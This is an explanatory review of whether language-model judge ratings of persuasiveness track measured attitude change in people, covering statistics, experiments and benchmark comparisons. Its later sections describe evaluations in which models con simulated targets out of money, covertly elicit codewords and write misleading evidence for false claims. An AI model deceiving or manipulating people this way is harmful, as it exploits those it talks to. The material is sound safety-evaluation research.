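# Language-model ratings of persuasiveness compared with measured attitude change in people

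## Persuasiveness ratings and attitude change: what each one measures

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change another person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Researchers measure it by asking readers how convincing a text seems, or by testing whether people's opinions change after they read it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate how convincing a text seems in seconds, but measuring attitude change still requires people. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, lists judging persuasiveness as one of three roles for AI in the field, alongside persuading and being the target of persuasion.

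A persuasiveness rating is a score for how convincing a text seems. Attitude change, which some studies call belief shift or opinion change, is the difference between a person's stated position before and after a message, or between the positions of people who received the message and people who did not. For example, a judge model (a language model instructed to score or compare texts) might give a persuasiveness rating of 4 out of 5 to a 250-word argument that cities should close their centres to private cars. If several hundred people read the same argument and their support for the closure rises by an average of two points on a 100-point scale, those two points are the attitude change.

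A persuasiveness rating and a measurement of attitude change can diverge even when both are accurate. An elegant case for something readers already believe may deserve a high rating without changing anyone's attitude. Readers might change their attitudes considerably after reading a clumsy paragraph if it contains one fact they had never heard. Ratings can also come from people instead of judge models. These ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, which is still separate from whether those same people changed their minds.

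### How a judge model arrives at a score

A judge model works from a prompt, the text a researcher gives it. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a typical prompt for judging summaries of news articles. Standing instructions tell the model to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 and to reply with a single digit. The request then states the task, lists the criteria, supplies the article and its summary, and asks again for one digit. A prompt for judging persuasiveness needs the same parts, with an argument in place of the summary. The criteria, called the rubric, may be a single line asking how convincing the text is, or they may spell out what separates a 3 from a 4. Whoever writes the more detailed kind has to decide beforehand what persuasiveness consists of.

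Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Narayanan calculates the score by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model put 60% on 4 and 40% on 3, the score would be 3.6. This method allows finer distinctions than whole-number scores and removes the randomness that comes from having the model generate a reply.

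The alternative to a single score is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge model sees two texts and picks the more persuasive one. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated methods, covering both formats, on the same fifteen language models. In the pairwise method, each model explains why one of two debate arguments is the better choice, and the judge compares that explanation with a fixed one by GPT-4. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because judge models can favour a text for its position. The final score is the share of wins, with a tie counted as half a win, so 0.5 means the judge rated the model as persuasive as the reference. Using a fixed reference also reduces the number of judgements. Comparing 100 texts with one another in both orders takes 9,900, while comparing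 each with one reference takes 200.

In one of their single-score methods, a persuader (the model or person that writes the argument or conducts the conversation) has up to ten turns to persuade a reluctant partner to agree to a harmless request. A judge model rates the persuader's effectiveness on a five-point rubric. The researchers record whether the partner gave in but do not include this in the score, so the rating can differ from the outcome.

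The partner in that exchange is itself a language model. Several of the nine methods use another kind of automated test, in which a model plays the listener and reports its own opinion before and after. This design copies an experiment on people, but it measures attitude change in a language model. As with a judge's rating, evidence is needed to show whether human attitudes change in the same way.

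### How experimenters measure attitude change

The simplest way to measure attitude change is to ask the same person for their view before and after they read an argument. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), the AI company Anthropic showed participants a claim on a subject such as content moderation or the ethics of space exploration and asked them to rate their support from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). Participants then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

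A person's answer can shift for reasons other than the argument. People may answer carelessly, or guess what the researcher hopes to see and answer accordingly (a demand effect). They may also stay close to their first answer to be consistent, which Anthropic lists as a possible anchoring effect; most of its participants moved by one point or not at all. As a check, Anthropic gave people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found an average shift close to zero. This is good evidence against pure carelessness but weaker evidence against demand effects, since a person who would never change their answer about the freezing point of water might still change it about the regulation of AI companions to please the researcher.

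A control group addresses more of these problems. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) asked each of 25,982 Americans for an opinion only once, so nobody had an earlier answer to stay consistent with. Some had just read a message by a language model or a human writer, and the control group had read nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the gap between their mean opinions estimates the messages' effect. For a language model of average size in the study, the gap was 5.77 percentage points.

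Asking people for their opinion only once, after they read a message, gives a noisier estimate of its effect because their opinions already differed widely before they read it. Suppose opinions on an issue have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30 points. If people answer both before and after reading, and their two answers correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of only about 19 points. Political scientists long worried that the first question would distort the second answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. The abstract of their working paper, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports a substantial gain in precision with "little to no bias". Many experimenters now ask twice and also keep a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues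 (2025) did so with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They measured the effect as the difference between the treated and control groups' average opinions after a conversation with a language model.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind records only what people tell a researcher a few minutes after the message. When the 2025 team surveyed participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Behaviour is even further removed from what these experiments measure. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone acted differently, and expected that one argument on a little-discussed subject would rarely change what people do.

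Attitude change also depends on the audience. The average effect across conditions in the 2025 experiments was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed. The same text can therefore change attitudes by different amounts in different samples, while a judge model that sees only the text gives it the same rating regardless of the sample.

### Why evaluators want the cheaper measure

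The 2025 experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, recruited participants through a paid survey platform, and needed approval from review boards at Oxford, MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer cannot easily repeat that for each new version of a model. Dementaviciute and colleagues collected about 2,500 scored attempts from each of fifteen models, about 37,000 in total, without any participants. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 automated methods from 27 papers, calls human studies "costly, slow, and constrained by ethical challenges".

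Ethics may be a stronger reason than money to use simulations instead of human studies, because regulators care most about harmful persuasion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. But a realistic test of a disinformation campaign would require running one, which Anthropic ruled out as unacceptably dangerous. Models can simulate both a con artist and a victim, so the test can be repeated without deceiving a real person.

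How closely ratings must track attitude change depends on how they are used. To pick the more persuasive of two models, an evaluator only needs texts with higher ratings to change attitudes more on average. To decide whether a model has crossed some threshold of danger, an evaluator must also know how many points of attitude change a given rating corresponds to. A developer who trains a model to earn high ratings needs the relation to hold even as the model learns to write what the rating model favors. In each case, the relation has to hold for the audience, topics and persuaders in question, including models developed after the relation was last tested.

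Earlier results give reason to check model ratings of persuasiveness against measured attitude change. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its automated scores did not correlate well with its human results. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe human validation as strong for methods that score arguments but mixed for those that track changes in belief or behaviour.

### Correlation, agreement and reliability

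Most comparisons between judges and people report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The ordinary version, r, is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. This division cancels the units, so r can be used to compare ratings out of 5 with shifts in percentage points. The rank version, ρ (rho), replaces each score with its rank and then computes r on the ranks. It is well suited to ranking models, and a single extreme value cannot dominate it. Adding a full point to every rating changes neither r nor ρ, so neither can be used to tell whether a judge is too generous across the board.

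For verdicts, such as which of two texts is more persuasive, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa (κ). It takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared their pairwise judge with 211 human verdicts and found 77% agreement and a κ of 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Those two figures mean that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 40% of the pairs.

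Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is real difference between items and not random noise. When the score is an average over n readers,

reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items / n)

so it rises as readers are added and the noise averages out. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the readers of each item at random into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. Each half has only half the readers, so a standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula) then scales the result up to the full number.

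### The attenuation formula and the noise ceiling

Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. To see why, treat each judge score as a stable part plus a random error, and treat each measured attitude change the same way. If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the stable parts, they add nothing on average to the covariance, the top half of r. They do add to both standard deviations, which make up the bottom half. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the consequence in 1904:

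observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × human reliability)

The "true" correlation is the one that would appear if both measures were free of noise. If it were 1 and the judge's ratings had no randomness, the observed correlation would be the square root of the human measure's reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines this noise ceiling as "the correlation between a perfect predictor and human ratings".

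The ceiling can be very low for attitude change. Suppose, hypothetically, that the true effects of a set of arguments have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that individual readers' shifts vary around each argument's true effect with a standard deviation of 20. With 3 readers per argument, the average shift typically misses the true effect by about 11.5 points, much more than the true effects differ from one another. Reliability is then 4 / (4 + 400/3), or about 0.03, and the ceiling is about 0.17. With 100 readers per argument, reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5 and the ceiling to about 0.71.

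| Readers per argument | Human reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A reported correlation of 0.17 could therefore come from a perfect judge with three readers per argument, or from a very poor judge, with a true correlation of 0.24, and a hundred readers per argument. To tell whether a weak correlation is due to the judge or the human measure, we need to know how noisy the human measure was.

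Real experiments fall within the table's range. The 2024 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 720 messages written by language models, so even if all 25,982 participants had read one, each message would have had about 36 readers. The standard deviation across messages, apart from differences between models and between issues, was 3.42 points, somewhat larger than in the example. However, participants answered only once. If we assume their opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points, reliability would be about 0.32, and a perfect judge of individual messages would reach a correlation of about 0.57. The experiment was designed to compare whole models, and each model's average pools many messages and many more readers.

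A study can still be informative with few readers per argument if it covers many arguments. Three thousand readers could cover 1,000 arguments with three readers each, or 30 arguments with a hundred each. The first plan lowers the maximum correlation the study can expect to observe, but 1,000 arguments are enough to estimate the correlation to within a few hundredths, so a true value of 0.17 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Estimates from small sets of items are much less precise. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that with fifteen models, a rank correlation whose true value is near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, so a result of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

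When researchers know the reliability, they can divide the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate what a noiseless human measure would have shown. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe images look to people, an observed correlation of 0.262 and a ceiling of 0.737 give a corrected value of about 0.36. This is still well below 1, so noise in the human measure explains only part of the shortfall, and most of it came from the model.

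The ceiling is also an estimate, and sometimes an uncertain one. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judge models on occupational tasks, workers' average ratings for each occupation had a reliability of 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. Given the uncertainty in that reliability, the ceiling could be anywhere from roughly 0.14 to 0.40, and the paper warns against treating the figure as a universal limit. After grouping into broader families, the same data had a reliability of 0.731. A judge's correlation with human ratings could therefore be low for single items and reasonably high for groups of them, even if its scores stayed the same. For persuasion, the equivalent step is from single arguments to whole persuaders, and correlations at these two levels should not be compared with each other.

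Ratings and attitude shifts also differ greatly in reliability. In the news-summary data that Narayanan used, a single rater's score had a reliability between 0.45 and 0.90, depending on the quality being rated and the panel, compared with 0.01 for the single reader in the worked example. The highest correlation a judge can reach with human ratings therefore tends to be high. A judge that was equally good at predicting ratings and attitude change would still correlate much more strongly with the ratings, so noise alone may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of result.

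Narayanan's results show that reliable ratings do not necessarily measure the same thing. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The largest judge model's ratings correlated at 0.55 on average with the experts' and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Noise cannot explain the 0.04, because the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves and their averages were about as reliable as the experts'. The two panels were consistently measuring different things, and the attenuation formula would not have revealed a problem with either, because it corrects only for random error. Similarly, a panel can agree closely on how convincing an argument seems, and its ratings can be highly reliable, even if the argument changes no one's mind.

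## How well judges match human ratings, and how well human ratings match attitude change

Most checks on judge models compare their scores with human ratings, because ratings cost far less to collect than measurements of attitude change. Anyone who uses the scores to predict attitude change is assuming that the judge agrees with readers about which texts are convincing, and that the texts readers find convincing are the ones that change attitudes. Computer scientists have mostly studied the first assumption. Communication researchers began studying the second long before judge models existed, because health campaigns often choose their advertisements by asking people which ones seem effective.

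### Judges and readers choosing between two arguments

Dementaviciute and colleagues found a κ of 0.62 between human verdicts and their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on one narrow task, comparing explanations for choosing a debate argument. The estimate is fairly loose, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.70, because it rests on only 211 verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the study that released the verdicts, reached a κ of only 0.46 on them. Dementaviciute and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge in two other tasks, but they had no human verdicts for those, so its agreement with people on them is unknown.

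Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, recruited 288 people to compare arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. Each person saw ten pairs from a pool of 50 and had to pick one argument from each, so about 58 people judged each pair. The judge model, GPT-5-mini, chose the same argument as the majority 72% of the time. With 50 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 83%.

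GPT-5-mini matched the majority of readers 72% of the time, slightly more often than a typical reader would. Two people who judged the same pair chose the same argument only 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.118. If a share p of readers prefers one argument, two random readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An average of 56% therefore corresponds to a split of about 67 to 33, and the average majority was smaller still if some pairs divided readers more evenly than others. A typical reader would therefore match the majority at most about 67% of the time. Bamberger and colleagues also left out one participant at a time and checked whether that person or the judge was closer to everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time. On this one topic, GPT-5-mini could stand in for a single human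 rater, but not for a panel of 58.

GPT-4, an older model, had already matched the majority verdict on debates about as often as a single human rater. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, used 833 political debates from debate.org, whose users voted for the side with the more convincing arguments or declared a tie. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict in 60.5% of debates, and individual voters matched it 60.7% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would give 33.3%, and Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, scored 24.9%. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cited an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which model and human judgements of persuasiveness were "fairly correlated".

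### Speeches, legal arguments and short rewrites

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of debate speeches on a five-point scale, which shows how far apart a judge thinks two texts are better than a simple choice between them does. The study used 631 speeches of about 600 words, each rated by 15 people and 23 language models. The raters stated how far they agreed that each text was a good opening speech for its side, which is closer to a judgement of quality than of persuasiveness.

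The researchers compared judges with individual raters by taking pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replacing one person with a judge, and recalculating the agreement. Several judges agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did consistently worse.

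The stronger judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. The speeches came from eight sources, ranging from expert human debaters to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When Sternlicht and colleagues averaged the scores for each source, five strong judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85 to 0.92. The largest Qwen model gave the experts about 4 out of 5, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. The gap between the two sources was therefore about 2.5 points in the model's scores but less than one point in the human ratings. The high correlations are also weak evidence that a judge could distinguish between two good speeches, because the sources varied so much in quality.

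Agreement was much lower for legal arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used arguments written by four language models for each side of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (κ = 0.116). Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first overall, and so did the judge models, which decided the cases after reading an argument from each side. But the judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, while one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge models were evidently influenced by something that these two graduates did not value, although the graduates agreed with each other too little to provide a strong standard.

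A much simpler program sometimes predicts human ratings better than a language model does. Barkar, Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Persuasiveness in Eloquence Competitions*, asked language models to rate the persuasiveness of public speaking without giving them any scored examples. The models' root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance between a prediction and the human score, was 0.8. Predictions from simple features of the speakers' vocabulary had an error of 0.51. Part of this gap could arise because the language models used the scale differently from people, as they did with the debate speeches, while a program fitted to human scores learns how people use the scale.

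In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models’ Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli and colleagues (2025) also fitted a model to human judgements. They had language models rewrite short texts to make them more or less persuasive, and several people compared each original with its rewrite on a relative scale. The LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources* page lists 2,700 such pairs. The fitted model takes two texts and estimates which one readers would find more persuasive, and by how much. When Dementaviciute and colleagues used it to score rewrites by fifteen models, the ranking was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.99. But the model was trained on how persuasive the language seemed to people, not on whether the texts changed their minds.

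### Whether the messages people rate highly change more minds

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for noise in the measures. They concluded that the result showed ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. Other researchers have since cited the paper as a reason to test messages by asking people to rate them.

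These were correlations across people. Those who rated a message as more effective also tended to hold attitudes closer to its position. A campaign needs to know whether messages with higher average ratings change attitudes more. That is a correlation across messages, and it can even have the opposite sign. Suppose six people with similar views are split at random into two groups, and each group reads a different message in favour of a recycling scheme.

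| | Ratings out of 7 | Support afterwards, out of 100 | Average rating | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 2, 4, 6 | 30, 50, 70 | 4 | 50 |
| Message B | 3, 5, 7 | 25, 45, 65 | 5 | 45 |

Ratings and support correlate at 0.90 across the six readers, but a campaign that chose the message with the higher average rating would choose B, which left its readers less supportive.

Ratings and outcomes may correlate across people largely because of what people thought beforehand. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an antismoking advertisement convincing and then quit as planned, while a smoker with no plan to quit dismisses the same advertisement and keeps smoking. Ratings and outcomes would then correlate even if the advertisement had no effect on either person. The same problem affects studies that follow people over time. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer reviewed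 six such studies of tobacco education messages and found that ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting, but both correlations could have arisen because smokers who were readier to quit rated the messages higher.

There is some evidence that finding a message convincing helps to persuade people. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two sets of responses to fear-based messages, with 202 and 204 participants. The data were more consistent with a model in which perceived effectiveness influences actual effectiveness than with the reverse. Both data sets were cross-sectional, with all answers collected at one time, so the direction of influence rests partly on the model's assumptions. Even if the direction is right, the finding concerns how a person responds to a message, and a campaign could not infer from it which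 of two messages would change more minds.

Daniel O'Keefe's 2018 review of message pretesting covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured outcomes, such as attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. O'Keefe also calculated rank correlations between ratings and outcomes across the messages in 35 studies, and these averaged −0.05.

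This may be because the messages differed too little for anyone to tell them apart. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message designers face. The typical choice made a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and the option that worked better on average could easily do worse in a new study.

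When true differences are this small, the less persuasive message will sometimes come out ahead in an experiment. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. If 50 people read each message, the better message will come out ahead in about 84% of experiments, so the noise ceiling for comparing pairs is 84%, even for a perfect pretest. But this noise would explain little of O'Keefe's result. A pretest that scored 58% under these conditions would really be picking the better message about 62% of the time, which is still not very useful.

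Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict which messages would persuade people on issues such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's press summary, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Predicting a message's effect on others is a different task from rating how convincing it seems to oneself, but people appear to be poor at both. A judge model that had learned from campaign professionals' advice might therefore be no better at rating persuasiveness.

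Measured attitudes are much more useful for choosing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. The relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" on all three. A campaign that cannot measure behaviour therefore has good reason to run a small experiment on attitudes. Attitude change is also a reasonable standard for testing judge models.

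### How two fairly good links can make a weak chain

Suppose a judge picks the same argument as most readers in 80% of pairs, and the argument that most readers prefer is the more effective one in 70% of pairs. Suppose also that the judge's disagreements with readers have nothing to do with which argument works. The judge then picks the more effective argument if it agrees with readers who are right, or disagrees with readers who are wrong:

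0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The two comparisons were 30 and 20 percentage points better than chance, but combining them gives a result only 12 points better. The result is weaker with the published figures. If we combine the 72% from Bamberger and colleagues with the 58% from O'Keefe's review, the judge would pick the more effective message about 54% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different messages and readers.

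Correlations shrink in a similar way. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with human ratings, and ratings correlate at 0.6 with attitude change across the same messages, the simplest estimate for the judge and attitude change is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This assumes that the judge has no connection with attitude change except through the ratings. Without that assumption, two correlations a and b allow any value in the range

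ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which for 0.7 and 0.6 runs from −0.15 to 0.99. The judge could do better than 0.42 if it gave credit for something that readers overlook when they rate a text but that still changes their minds, such as an unfamiliar fact. It could do worse if it shared only the readers' tastes in writing, and those tastes had no bearing on attitude change. Finding out which is true requires judge scores and attitude change for the same messages.

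The debate.org data allowed a limited test of this kind, because voters also recorded which side they agreed with before and after each debate. Rescala and colleagues gave the models each voter's demographic details and other beliefs, and asked them to predict the voter's position. GPT-4 predicted the position after the debate correctly 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for crowdworkers on the same task and 33.3% for guessing. But it had predicted the position before the debate correctly 42.8% of the time, so it gained almost nothing from also reading the arguments. These figures are not directly comparable with the 60.5% for picking the better debater, because an individual's position is harder to predict than a majority verdict and the figures come from 751 votes on three topics. They still show that a model could match a typical voter's judgement of who argued better and be poor at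 predicting voters' positions after the debate.

### Which automated methods researchers have checked against people

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of automated methods, found a similar divide. Researchers had checked only some of the methods against people. Among those, agreement was strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

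Simulated listeners face a harder test than argument scorers because they have to match how real listeners' beliefs change, while an argument scorer can pass by matching human ratings. "Strong" validation of an argument scorer is therefore good evidence that its scores match human ratings, but it doesn't test whether those ratings match attitude change.

### Nine methods on the same fifteen models

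Dementaviciute and colleagues tested, without human participants, whether different automated methods agree about which models are most persuasive. They compared fifteen models, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one, and GPT-4.1 mini simulated every listener.

The table also gives each method's rank correlation with general capability, which the researchers measured with two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

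| Method | What the evaluated model does | What determines its score | Correlation with capability (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a debatable claim in a conversation | Change in the simulated listener's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Explains why one argument is a better choice than another | A judge's comparison with an explanation by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Encourages a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in that person's stated intention | 0.63 |
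| Rewrite Text | Makes a human text more persuasive | The scorer by Pauli and colleagues | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Tries to get another model to say a codeword | Whether the other model says it without noticing | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talks a reluctant partner into a harmless request | A judge's rating of effectiveness | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist asking for money | Dollars that the simulated target gives | −0.04 |
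| False Claim | Writes misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the simulated reader gives that answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer against two other models | How far the other two move towards it | Not calculated |

Seven models came first on at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The results of Mislead Debate were too unstable for the main analysis, partly because of a limit on message length. The average rank correlation among the other eight methods was 0.25. These methods had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29. The choice of models is a larger source of uncertainty, and allowing for it gives an interval from 0.00 to 0.50.

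Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which tended to rank near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the five larger models they used through online services. Five models are very few for a rank correlation, but regulators worry most about models like these.

Five of the eight methods (Subjective Opinion, Rationale, Reduce Meat, Rewrite Text and Benign Request) involve rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence. Their rankings of the models agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.56. The other three methods, MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim, are manipulative, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with those of the rational methods. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational methods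 and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones.

This division is tentative because Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping eight methods, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts. Grouping the methods by whether they score arguments, beliefs or behaviour did not help explain the rankings either. The average correlation was 0.13 between methods that scored the same kind of thing and 0.30 between methods that scored different kinds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

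Refusals account for some of the disagreement. The main analysis scored refused attempts as zero. When the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from excluding Claude Fable 5.1's results on MakeMeSay, which it had refused to play at all. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time.

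On False Claim, where the task was to support a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead. The share of paragraphs that declined the task, openly or otherwise, ranged from 12% for one model to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that declined more tended to score lower (ρ = −0.81), so the original ranking mostly measured willingness to do the task. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that argued for the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models, and False Claim's average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

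General capability explains another part of the results. The ranking from Subjective Opinion was closer to the capability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion method. Its correlation with Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01 once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted. Some link with capability is reasonable, since a model that wanders off topic will persuade few people. In the large 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared once the analysis adjusted for basics such as coherence and staying on topic. Two automated methods might therefore agree because both reward competent writing, even if neither shows which of two competent models changes more minds.

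### What disagreement between automated scores reveals about people

The nine-method comparison did not measure attitude change in people, so it cannot identify the method that comes closest to them. It does limit how close all the methods could be. Suppose there were a single correct ranking of the fifteen models by their effect on people. If k methods have an average correlation of r̄ with one another, their average correlation with that ranking can be no higher than

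√((1 + (k − 1) × r̄) / k)

For eight methods with an average of 0.25, the limit is about 0.59. One or two of the eight could match people very well, but only if others matched people poorly. For the five rational methods, with an average of 0.56, the limit is about 0.80.

Even if the five rational methods produce similar rankings, those rankings could still be far from the human one. The methods might agree because they all rank capable models higher, or because most of them use the same judge or the same simulated listener. Changing the judge or the listener moderately changed some results. With a Claude model as the judge, the ranking on Benign Request correlated with the original at 0.73, but the rankings on Rationale and MakeMeSay barely changed.

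There may also be no single human ranking of models. A model whose essays change many minds could be bad at conning people, in which case rankings based on people's responses would differ between tasks, as the automated methods' rankings do. The limit of 0.59 would then no longer apply, and each method would need to be tested against people on the task it uses.

Such a test would also need a rule for scoring refusals. A model that refuses to write evidence for a false claim will not persuade human readers of that claim, so a score of zero is accurate for the model as released. But that score would badly underestimate how persuasive the model would be if someone removed its safeguards.

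## Experiments with single written messages

Single-message experiments are the simplest setting for comparing persuasiveness ratings with attitude change, because a judge model can score exactly the text that people read before reporting their attitudes. Anthropic's 2024 study is an early example that is often cited, mainly for a short remark about automated scoring.

### Anthropic's attempt to automate its own experiment

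Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected people to have few settled views, with a supporting and an opposing claim for each, making 56 claims. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and Anthropic promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Five Claude models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus, each wrote four arguments per claim, using a different prompt for each argument. One prompt asked for an argument that would convince a sceptic, another for an expert's mix of rhetorical techniques, and a third for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources. In total, there were 23 arguments per claim and 1,288 overall.

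The study had 3,832 participants. Each argument's score was the average attitude change of three readers on a seven-point scale, and most readers moved 0 or 1 point. Within each size class, newer Claude models changed attitudes more than older ones, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments did about as well as the human ones.

Anthropic also tried to use models in place of the participants, by generating claims and arguments and measuring how views shifted. It reported that the model-based scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". It did not publish a correlation coefficient or the prompt for the automated test.

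Anthropic described this test as using a model to simulate a reader, not to rate a text, so the remark is only indirect evidence about persuasiveness ratings. The "human judgments" were measurements of attitude change, because participants rated their support for the claim and did not rate the argument.

Anthropic suggested three possible causes of the mismatch between model ratings and measured attitude change, but tested none of them. Models might favour their own arguments over human ones. They might be sycophantic, shifting their stance by too readily agreeing with whatever they read. Or they might lack pragmatic reasoning, the grasp of context and social meaning that judging persuasion requires.

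These causes would affect the scores differently. Favouritism would raise the scores of Claude's arguments relative to human ones, but it could leave the order of any one author's arguments unchanged. A sycophantic model would shift towards almost every argument, so its scores would be high and close together. If the problem were weak pragmatic reasoning, the scores of more capable models should be closer to the attitude change measured in people.

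### What three readers per argument can show

A fourth possible cause is noise in the human scores. Suppose individual readers' shifts vary around an argument's true effect with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the true effects of different arguments have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With three readers per argument, reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 1/3), or about 0.11, so even perfect model scores would be expected to correlate with the human scores at only about 0.33 (the noise ceiling). Anthropic's finding that the model scores did not correlate well with the human results would then not distinguish accurate scores from useless ones.

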